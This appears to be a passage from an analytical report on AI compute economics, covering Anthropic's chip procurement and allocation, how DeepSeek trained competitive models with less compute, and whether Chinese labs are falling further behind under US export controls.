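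Chips could not arrive that quickly. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it had decided on much of its April 2026 capacity around the start of 2025, when its run-rate revenue was about $1 billion. Customers ran into usage limits and outages. In April Anthropic signed large new deals with Amazon and Google and added the cloud company CoreWeave as a supplier, and in May it rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX to raise the limits. Contracts with Microsoft and smaller cloud companies added more capacity.

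Buying capacity at short notice usually costs more per chip, as Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus, and it also raises prices for everyone else. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting chips had risen about 30% that year and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. A successful lab can therefore reduce its rivals' access to compute while improving its own.

According to Anthropic's prospectus, customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. The company warns that if it has too little compute or divides it badly, it may be unable to train competitive models or serve its customers properly. A company selling shares has reason to say demand exceeds supply, and its lawyers have reason to list every possible risk, but the usage limits and the expensive short-term rentals support the claim that the shortage was real.

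### Customers and researchers share the same chips

Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource" and does not say how it decides who gets it. A final training run occupies thousands of connected chips for weeks, and customers complain as soon as a service slows down. Experiments are easier to postpone, so they are probably the first thing a lab cuts when it runs short of chips, and the harm appears only later, in a weaker model.

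Anthropic does not seem to have cut back in that way. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Free access to Claude took at most another 7%, leaving at least 66% for training, research and internal use, compared with about half the year before. Spending on training, research and internal use grew nearly fivefold, while spending on paying customers grew 2.3-fold. The 66% overstates what researchers got, because it includes final training runs and employees' own use of Claude as well as experiments.

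Each dollar Anthropic spent on serving paying customers brought in almost $7 of revenue on average. If demand exceeded supply, it could have earned more immediately by moving chips from research to customers. It kept most of its compute for research anyway, which suggests that its managers expected this compute to improve its models enough to outweigh the lost sales, though they could be mistaken.

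Safety research uses the same chips. Anthropic reported that this work received 6% of its compute for AI research and development during a sample week in July.

How the labs divide their chips also changes the comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI. By Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training. If Anthropic used two thirds of its 1.19 million for the same purposes, it had about 790,000, or 90% of OpenAI's figure. Applying the same shares to the reported cloud bills gives only 56%. The shares come from different periods, so neither percentage is precise. Still, Anthropic was probably less far behind in research compute than in total compute, so its lead is weaker evidence that a lab can win with few chips.

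Serving customers can take up most of the chips at a lab that has far fewer than its rivals. Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting delivery demands consumed most of his team's resources, while OpenAI and other American companies devoted "a massive amount of compute" to next-generation research, Mint reported. If a hypothetical lab with a million chips needs 300,000 for its customers, and a smaller one with 100,000 needs 60,000, the first has ten times as many chips in total but 17.5 times as many for research. In the short run, a popular product can therefore widen the gap in research compute between labs with many chips and labs with few.

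Over a longer period, a lab's computing power depends on whether its customers pay it enough to buy more chips, and on whether anyone will sell it those chips. American export controls blocked direct sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, so Alibaba could not spend its revenue on computing power as freely as Anthropic could.

### What could break the loop

A rival with a better model can take away customers. Anthropic's revenue grew 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and about 45% in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were less good in practice than their rivals. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that OpenAI's coding tool Codex was also gaining users quickly, and that large customers were pushing their staff towards in-house tools and limiting their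 AI spending. Yet Anthropic ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index in both early August and early September. Either the index didn't measure what customers cared about, or most of the slowdown had nothing to do with model quality.

Anthropic kept receiving chips despite one slower quarter. Its compute spending rose by roughly 80% in the third quarter, faster than its revenue, and a small operating profit became a loss. Because labs order chips so far ahead, a lab that loses its lead still receives the chips it ordered while it was winning, which gives it time to recover but also leaves it with the bill.

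That makes a funding shortage more dangerous. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, enough to cover more than three years of compute at its third-quarter rate of spending. But its commitments had reached $895.4 billion by the end of September, and Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest deals alone will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace, so it needs much more revenue or new investors to pay for what it has ordered.

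Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that the danger is partly in the timing. Anthropic loses sales if its chips arrive late, and it pays for idle chips if customers come later than expected.

The owners of chips could also refuse to rent them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute while developing rival models, and Anthropic warned in a draft of its prospectus that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The three companies' cloud businesses also brought in almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so it could lose both chips and customers in a dispute with one of them.

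Google and Amazon seem unlikely to suddenly refuse to supply Anthropic, since they also own shares in it and their main contracts run until 2033 and 2036. SpaceX can leave more easily, because either side can end its leases on 90 days' notice from early 2027. A new lab with no long contracts would have much less protection.

### Evidence that could separate the two directions

Some labs did not get their chips through the success of their models, so they offer better evidence of whether chips make labs strong. Google and Meta bought theirs largely with advertising money, and xAI got its Colossus supercomputer before it had many customers. All three reached the frontier or came close to it, which supports the idea that chips help. But Meta and xAI also fell far behind while they had plenty of chips. Three labs are a small sample, and the money that buys chips also pays for researchers, so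 even these cases do not isolate the effect of compute.

Whether a lab's chips or its strong models came first is only limited evidence of which caused the other. Anthropic's models overtook OpenAI's before its compute did, so a lab can take the lead without having the most compute. But investors often pay for chips because they expect a team to succeed, so even when the chips come before a good model, the team's skill may be the reason for both.

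A change in chip supply unrelated to the quality of a lab's models would be better evidence. Suppose a construction delay halves the planned compute of one group of labs and leaves a similar group untouched. If the first group's best models score 4 ECI points lower than the second group's a year later, then halving compute lowered their scores by about 4 points, provided that the delay affected the models only by reducing compute. The comparison needs to run for many months, because labs take a long time to build models and can at first protect their final training runs by cutting experiments.

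Real delays seldom isolate the effect of computing power, since a badly managed lab may have late data centres and weak models for the same reason. A disruption in Taiwan, which has most of the world's capacity for making advanced chips, would originate outside the labs, but it would affect nearly all of them and leave few unaffected labs for comparison.

Export controls are the closest thing so far to a natural experiment, because they restrict Chinese labs regardless of how good their models are. Lin says customers used up the compute his team needed for research, which is what one would expect if chips matter. But UBS estimates that Chinese internet companies also invested only about a tenth as much as their American counterparts in 2025. The controls caused some of that gap, but nobody has shown how much.

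## How did DeepSeek come close with far less compute?

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, nearly matched OpenAI's best released model in January 2025 with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. Its engineers had designed a model that needs unusually few operations per token, and they added reasoning training within months after OpenAI showed that it worked. Meta and xAI fell behind despite having plenty of chips, and DeepSeek's history is a test of whether a lab needs a lot of compute to keep up at all.

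### What the 5.6 million dollars paid for

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, the open-weight model on which it later built R1. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The 6*ND* formula gives its training compute:

$$C \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

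Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before DeepSeek's V3, took about 11 times as much compute to train. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat every other open-weight model. The compute comparison is more reliable than one with a closed model because both companies published their models' parameter and token counts.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. It priced the run at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour:

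| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Epoch AI's calculations suggest that V3 could have been trained with as little compute as DeepSeek reported, which some people doubted. The reported length of the run implies that the chips averaged about 23% of their peak 8-bit throughput, which is not implausibly high. Epoch also pointed out that Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 and scored much worse, and attributed the difference to V3's better algorithms.

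V3 was cheap because it needed few operations, not because DeepSeek ran its chips unusually fast. By the same figures, each H800 did about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in pre-training. An H100 working in the more common 16-bit format at 40% utilisation does about 4 × 10¹⁴.

The $5.6 million leaves out most of what it costs to run a lab. It doesn't include salaries or, according to the technical report, earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also counts the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them for only eight weeks. Renting 2,048 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $36 million.

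DeepSeek's experiments may have cost more than V3's final training run. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research compute spending at three companies, including the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.AI. If DeepSeek's spending was similar, the compute used to develop V3 would have cost more than $11 million even at rental prices.

### How V3 saved compute

Most of V3's saving in training comes from its mixture-of-experts design. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, plus one that every token passes through. A router scores the 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight that score highest. Using all 671 billion parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as much compute. The actual saving is smaller, because a model that used all its parameters for every token could match V3's quality with far fewer than 671 billion.

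The experts sit on different chips, so if the router sends too much work to a few experts, their chips delay all the others. Labs usually discourage this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that affects only the routing. After every training step, the software lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones. V3 also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance.

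A second design, latent attention, saves memory when the model runs. A language model stores numbers about every earlier token and uses them to produce the next one. V3 compresses these to 576 numbers per token in each layer, while a standard design with the same number of attention heads would store 32,768. Many rivals already used simpler ways to store less, so V3's practical advantage over them was smaller. Latent attention also matters for training, because the model writes a very large amount of text during reinforcement learning.

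DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, while most labs used 16 bits. A chip can do up to twice as many 8-bit operations per second, and the numbers take half the memory. Rounding errors are larger, though, so DeepSeek kept some calculations at higher precision. V3's speed per chip was no better than that of a good 16-bit run on H100s, so the 8-bit format may have mainly made up for the H800's slow connections between chips. Software that let the chips exchange data while computing also helped make up for them.

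Little of this was entirely new in V3. Google researchers had built large mixture-of-experts models years earlier, and DeepSeek had already used latent attention and its finer-grained experts in V2. In the V3 technical report, DeepSeek claims to have introduced the routing bias and to be the first to show that 8-bit training works for an extremely large model.

Outside engineers mostly credited DeepSeek's execution. *DeepSeek-V3 & DeepSeek-R1 Technical Reports*, from the chip company Graphcore, attributes V3's efficiency to excellent engineering and incremental improvements to its mixture-of-experts design. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, calls the model extremely good for its compute but notes some scepticism about how many of the techniques were breakthroughs.

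Mertens and colleagues' estimate of DeepSeek's efficiency is probably too low, since they counted all of V3's parameters and not just the active ones.

### Teaching V3 to reason

DeepSeek turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method that its researchers had introduced in 2024. Reinforcement learning has to establish whether an answer is better or worse than the model's usual standard. The older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict that standard, and the second model is usually about as large as the first. GRPO does without it. The model answers each question several times, and the group's average reward becomes the standard:

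$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here *rᵢ* is the reward for answer *i*, *G* is the number of answers, and *Aᵢ* determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Suppose the model answers a question 16 times, gets it right 4 times and receives a reward of 1 for each right answer. Each right answer has an *A* of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

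Training with GRPO takes less compute than training with PPO but doesn't clearly produce better models. In an experiment with a small model, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that PPO did much worse than GRPO with PPO's usual settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning.

Guo and colleagues first trained a version called R1-Zero without human examples of reasoning. They gave it problems with checkable answers and rewarded only correct results and the right format. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so they built R1 using example answers and further rounds of training.

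All of this took 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rental price. DeepSeek gained nearly 7 ECI points by adding about 5% to the chip time V3 had needed. The chip-hour count again excludes preliminary experiments, which the team ran on a smaller model with older chips.

R1's total training compute was probably only slightly above V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because reinforcement learning added little. R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, and the limits on answer length cap the total at about 0.2 trillion tokens. R1's own reinforcement learning took less than half as much chip time as R1-Zero's. Epoch AI's outside estimate for the reinforcement learning was much higher, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, $1 million and 2 trillion generated tokens.

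### How close R1 came to o1

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gives a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1, ten times as much. For the o1 figure, Epoch assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. OpenAI has confirmed neither assumption, so the true ratio could be much larger or smaller.

The table shows some of the scores in Guo and colleagues' paper. The researchers took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because they had difficulty using the model from mainland China, so o1 may have been tested under different conditions.

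| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (recalling facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

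R1 and o1 were practically tied in mathematics and on most coding tests. R1 was somewhat weaker in science and far weaker at recalling facts, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that model size matters more for knowledge than for mathematics. On the ECI, R1 is 2.6 points behind o1, a gap about as large as the index's margin of error. R1 also shared first place with o1 and a Google model on Arena in late January 2025, after an adjustment for the style of the answers.

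R1 came out about one month after the full version of o1 and four months after o1-preview. But OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024 and released it the following April, so DeepSeek was further behind the best model OpenAI had working than behind the one customers could use.

### DeepSeek's answer to falling short was more compute

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that bans on shipments of advanced chips were. The low cost of V3's final run makes the claim about money easy to believe. The claim about chips is harder to check, because the V3 and R1 papers list the chips used for those models, not the company's whole stock.

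DeepSeek's next major paper, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025), warned that the gap between closed and open models appeared to be widening. It named three causes, which were too little compute for post-training, attention designs that handle long texts inefficiently, and weak performance on agentic tasks. DeepSeek had raised its own spending on reinforcement learning to more than 10% of the cost of pre-training, and found that scores kept rising as it spent more.

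V3.2 roughly matched GPT-5, then four months old, on reasoning tests but trailed Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released only weeks before. The gap was again widest on knowledge. V3.2 scored 93.1% on the 2025 AIME, close to Gemini's 95.0%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, it scored 25.1% to Gemini's 37.7%. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes the model's narrower knowledge to its smaller total training compute, and DeepSeek plans to close the gap with more pre-training.

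A special version, V3.2-Speciale, matched Gemini 3 Pro in mathematics and reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but it needed much longer answers. In one mathematics competition it scored 99.2% to Gemini's 97.5% with almost twice as many tokens, and on Codeforces programming problems it needed 3.5 times as many to reach about the same rating. Speciale made up for part of its disadvantage by using more compute for each answer. That is difficult for a lab with few chips and many users, so DeepSeek limited the length of answers in the standard version.

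The promised increase in pre-training came with V4. Nvidia (2026) dates the V4-Pro preview to 23 April 2026, and its listing for an updated version, V4-Pro-0813, gives 13 August. The parameter and token counts below come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and training compute is again calculated as 6*ND*.

| Model | Parameters, active / total | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion / 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
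| V4-Flash | 13 billion / 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion / 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

V4-Flash shows how much more efficient DeepSeek had become. It used about a quarter less training compute than V3, yet in DeepSeek's internal tests its base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks. V4 is also much more efficient on long texts. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs only 27% of the operations per token that V3.2 would, and a tenth of the memory for earlier tokens.

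V4-Pro came out 16 months after V3 and used three times as much training compute. At their earlier growth rate of 4.2-fold a year, the industry's largest training runs would have grown about sevenfold in that time. V4-Pro used a fifth of the training compute of Behemoth, which Meta never released, and about a fiftieth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which was already nine months old when V4-Pro came out.

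With that budget, DeepSeek stayed fairly close. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It estimates V4-Pro's lag in reasoning at roughly three to six months. On agentic tasks in DeepSeek's internal tests, V4-Pro only approached Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in 2025. The V4 preview came out on the same day as GPT-5.5 Pro, so the comparison no longer included OpenAI's best model.

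DeepSeek was not at the front in the autumn either. On 4 September, three weeks after the August update, it ranked below two other Chinese labs, Moonshot and Z.AI, on the Artificial Analysis index.

### Why matching o1 was easier than leading

R1 refutes the claim that compute is necessary if a lab one month and two or three ECI points behind is still at the frontier, and if the estimated tenfold compute gap is roughly right. DeepSeek has never set the record, however, so it has never been at the frontier if that requires setting the record at least occasionally.

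A lab that follows also has an easier task than one that leads. OpenAI had to find out whether large-scale reinforcement learning would make a model reason, and pay for the attempts that failed. DeepSeek could start out knowing that it worked. Epoch AI notes that several labs released reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. DeepSeek may have had other help from its rivals, since Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

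DeepSeek's timing was also unusually good. Reasoning training was so new that a large improvement took only a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of chip time, which even a lab with few chips could afford. Within a year DeepSeek was spending the equivalent of more than 10% of its pre-training cost on reinforcement learning and wanted to spend more. As this spending grows, a tenfold difference in chips matters more.

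DeepSeek published its methods, and other labs have used them. Moonshot used latent attention in Kimi K2, and Alibaba used GRPO to train Qwen3. Meta's Llama 4, released four months after V3, was also a mixture of experts trained in 8-bit arithmetic, although Meta may have chosen both techniques before it saw DeepSeek's work. DeepSeek has also borrowed from others, training V4 with Muon, an optimiser that outside researchers developed, and adapting another group's design for connecting the model's layers.

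If labs with many chips adopt the same methods, they become more efficient by about the same factor, so a lab with ten times DeepSeek's compute keeps that advantage. DeepSeek could offset its disadvantage only while it was more skilled than its rivals, or while they had not yet copied what it did better. Rivals do not automatically succeed in copying. Meta had V3's report and far more chips, and it gave Llama 4 a similar general design, but the model scored no higher than V3.

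## Has the gap between labs with many chips and labs with few been growing?

The gap grew little, if at all, until the summer of 2026. Chinese labs, which make up most of the labs with little compute near the frontier, had perhaps a tenth of their American rivals' compute and usually stayed four to eight months behind them. The gap has probably widened since then, but the new American rules on rented chips are too recent to explain much of the increase, and several other things changed in the same months.

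### A tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.AI (also called Zhipu), spent together, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI outspent them by even more. China's big internet companies have much more money than these two labs, but UBS put the internet companies' combined capital spending that year at around $57 billion, about a tenth of what their American counterparts spent, Mint reported. Capital spending is only a loose guide to compute, because it covers more than AI and leaves out rented chips.

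It is harder to say whether the ratio has changed. Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the gap in total compute had stayed about the same, while the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically. Comparing individual training runs doesn't settle the question, because the ratio depends heavily on which American model one picks. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only a quarter more than DeepSeek's V3 had taken a year earlier. Epoch speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking. Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much as GPT-5 and scored lower.

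### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI measures the lag with the ECI. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests. AISI's results come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. CAISI assessed only Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and named the American models it resembled, so the lag in CAISI's rows is the number of months between those models' release dates and GLM-5.2's.

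| Source | What it compares with the frontier | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Open-weight models, cyber skills | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
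| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber skills | Models from April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber skills | June 2026 | 4 months |

Epoch's estimate of the lag for open-weight models rose by a month and AISI's estimate of the lag for cyber skills fell by two or three months, but neither change is a clear trend.

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, yet over almost the same years Epoch's average lag was seven months for Chinese models and only three for open-weight ones. Part of the difference may come from how Epoch decides that one model has caught up with another. A Chinese model must score within one ECI point of the older American model. Epoch's 2026 estimate for open-weight models uses a more lenient rule. Epoch re-estimates the scores many times from resampled data and counts a model as level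 if it comes out ahead at least 5% of the time. If Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the 2026 average would rise from four months to six. If the earlier three-month estimate used an equally lenient rule, that would explain some of its short lag. Meta's Llama models, which were open-weight but American, probably explain some of it too.

The frontier also moves in jumps, so a follower's measured lag depends on which frontier model it is compared with. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that counting from the nearest frontier model above the follower underestimates the lag, while counting from the nearest one below overestimates it. Kimi K2.6, for example, had overtaken GPT-5, which was eight months old, but not Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old, so its lag could be counted as either five or eight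 months. Jumps also explain Epoch's maximum lag of 14 months, which is how long GPT-4 had been out when a Chinese model first passed it in May 2024.

The measured gap also depends on the kind of test. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as reverse engineering, AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tests longer attacks on simulated computer networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these longer tests, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns that the results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber skill that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

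Developers' own claims are a poor guide to how far behind they are. According to CAISI's full assessment, Z.AI placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. That placement would mean a lag of two months or less.

### Did the lag grow to nine months in the autumn?

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that the lag could reach nine months. This projection starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models and adds time for tighter chip rules and stronger defences against distillation, but the article does not explain how it arrives at nine.

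The same article reports that Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, Z.AI's August model, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Measured in ECI points, this gap may be the same as in the spring, when the lag was four months. At the recent pace Epoch AI measured, 14 ECI points a year, six to seven months is 7 or 8 points. The average gap between open-weight models and the frontier from January to May was 8 points.

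Scores on the Artificial Analysis index changed much more. GLM-5.3 scored 60 in August, three points behind Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 18 points. Nine of the 15 extra points came from the switch to version 5 of the index. The other six came mostly from Fable 5.2, which beat the previous leader by seven points while Kimi gained one.

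The new tests may well be fairer than the old ones. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* notes that high scores directly affect Chinese labs' share prices, and that many companies, not only Chinese ones, buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind. If such tuning inflated Chinese models' scores on the old index, they were further behind all along, and the nine points do not show that they fell back in the autumn. The last six points are better evidence of a widening gap, though they depend largely on one new American model.

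### Why a constant ratio of compute gives a constant lag

Epoch AI suggests, tentatively, that the capability gap has held steady because the compute gap has. A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose capability depends on a lab's compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. The leaders' compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and everyone's methods improve by a factor *a*. If a follower has 1/*R* of the leaders' compute, it reaches each capability level later than they do by

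$$L = \frac{\ln R}{\ln (g \times a)} \text{ years}$$

If *R* is 10, *g* is 4.2 (the yearly growth of the largest training runs since 2018) and *a* is 3 (the low end of the shared progress that Mertens and colleagues' study implies), the lag is 0.91 years, or 11 months. It stays constant as long as *R*, *g* and *a* do, although the absolute difference in compute more than quadruples every year.

Real lags of four to seven months are shorter than this model predicts. Under the model, followers would have to make up a factor of about two to four in some other way, perhaps with better algorithms or by learning from the leaders' AI models.

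The lag is also not very sensitive to compute. If *R* doubled from 10 to 20, the lag would grow by only about three months. A two-month error in measuring the lag is easy to make and could hide a 50% change in the compute ratio. So the compute gap could have widened considerably even if the lag stayed steady.

The steady lag could also exist even if compute hardly matters. If followers need about half a year to work out what the leaders did and copy it, the lag would be steady whatever the ratio of chips. Telling these explanations apart would require a change in compute that was unrelated to the labs' quality.

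### Export controls as an experiment

American export controls come closest to such a change. Nvidia has needed a licence to ship chips such as the H100 to China since 2022, yet Chinese labs did not fall further behind over the following years. At first, this looks like evidence that compute matters little.

However, the controls left a large gap. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. Chinese companies could therefore rent Nvidia chips in third countries, though Mint reported that such deals were roundabout and usually left them with fewer chips than their American competitors.

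BIS also loosened the controls in January 2026, when it moved from presuming that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 to China to judging them case by case, as Baker McKenzie explains. Beijing then told some companies to buy the chips only for "necessary" uses. Nobody outside the labs knows how much compute the controls took away from them, so the steady lag up to mid-2026 is weak evidence of what a severe cut would do.

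Domestic chips did not make up the difference. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025), and Mint reported that the lab turned to Nvidia chips for part of the work. This is the clearest case so far of a shortage of suitable chips slowing a capable lab. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues that the shortage of advanced chips and memory still limits the country's computing power.

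### The November rule and the delayed models

On 19 November 2026 the United States extended its controls to rented chips. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies from using remote computing to get around its hardware restrictions. The new rule requires a licence if a data centre anywhere in the world gives a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of advanced computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group, and that the rule can cover chips a data centre already has. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly three times that many chips.

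That month Z.AI missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, a flagship model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a story carried by The Business Times, that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the chip rule could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware cites Reuters but attributes the delay to reduced access to chips. The rule was only days old, so it could hardly have delayed a model due that month.

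Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model every six months since July 2025, but expects to need 12 months or more between releases if it loses all access to compute abroad, according to another unnamed source. Even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before, a 12-month gap would increase Moonshot's average lag by three months, because a lab falls further behind every day between releases.

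A complete cut-off is not certain. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and BIS will consider requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Having fewer chips and doing less distillation should affect different stages of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation mainly affect post-training, and therefore the smaller updates between flagship models. Losing rented chips would do more harm to the large pre-training runs behind the flagships.

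The labs also differ in how much they depend on rented chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. All four labs face similar defences against distillation, the same American rivals and the same benchmarks, so if Moonshot and Alibaba fall further behind than the other two in 2027, the loss of rented chips is a likely reason. This comparison would be imperfect, because the labs chose their own suppliers and problems with Huawei's chips could also slow Z.AI and DeepSeek.

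### What Chinese lab leaders expect

Chinese lab leaders were already divided before the November rule. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of Z.AI, said that the gap with the United States might be widening. Chip.pl's *Przepaść w zasobach obliczeniowych dla AI może być decydująca* reports that one of his reasons was that American labs keep many advanced models private. If he is right, Epoch's lags are too short, because Epoch counts only released models. Tang had little commercial reason to be pessimistic, as Z.AI had just sold shares to the public.

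At the same conference, Alibaba's Justin Lin gave a 20% or lower chance that any Chinese company would overtake companies like OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. Mint described this as an on-the-spot guess. Overtaking is much harder than keeping up, so the low odds are consistent with a constant lag.

Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to lead Tencent's AI work, is more optimistic. He thinks the world's leading AI company in three to five years could well be Chinese, and points to how quickly China has scaled up other technologies, such as electric cars. But he also told the conference that the main bottleneck was chip manufacturing capacity. He seems to be counting on China eventually making enough chips, rather than on its labs winning without them.

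Chinese chips may take some time to catch up with Nvidia's. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT has a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, while Tom's Hardware reports 35 to 50 × 10¹⁵ for Nvidia's Rubin. Chan expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to widen in the near term, although Chinese labs could become less vulnerable to foreign controls as they adapt to domestic chips.

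Epoch AI also raises the possibility that followers would fall further behind even if they continued to have a tenth as much compute as the leaders. Labs with more chips can run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research, so their methods would improve faster than everyone else's.

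## Can better algorithms make up for fewer chips?

Better algorithms can make up for fewer chips only until the labs with more chips adopt the same algorithms. Compute efficiency improves several-fold a year, enough to offset a tenfold gap in compute within about two years. But most improvements spread to every serious lab, and the labs with the most chips have found many of the biggest ones first. A lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute can therefore build much better models every year without getting any closer to the frontier.

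### How fast compute efficiency improves

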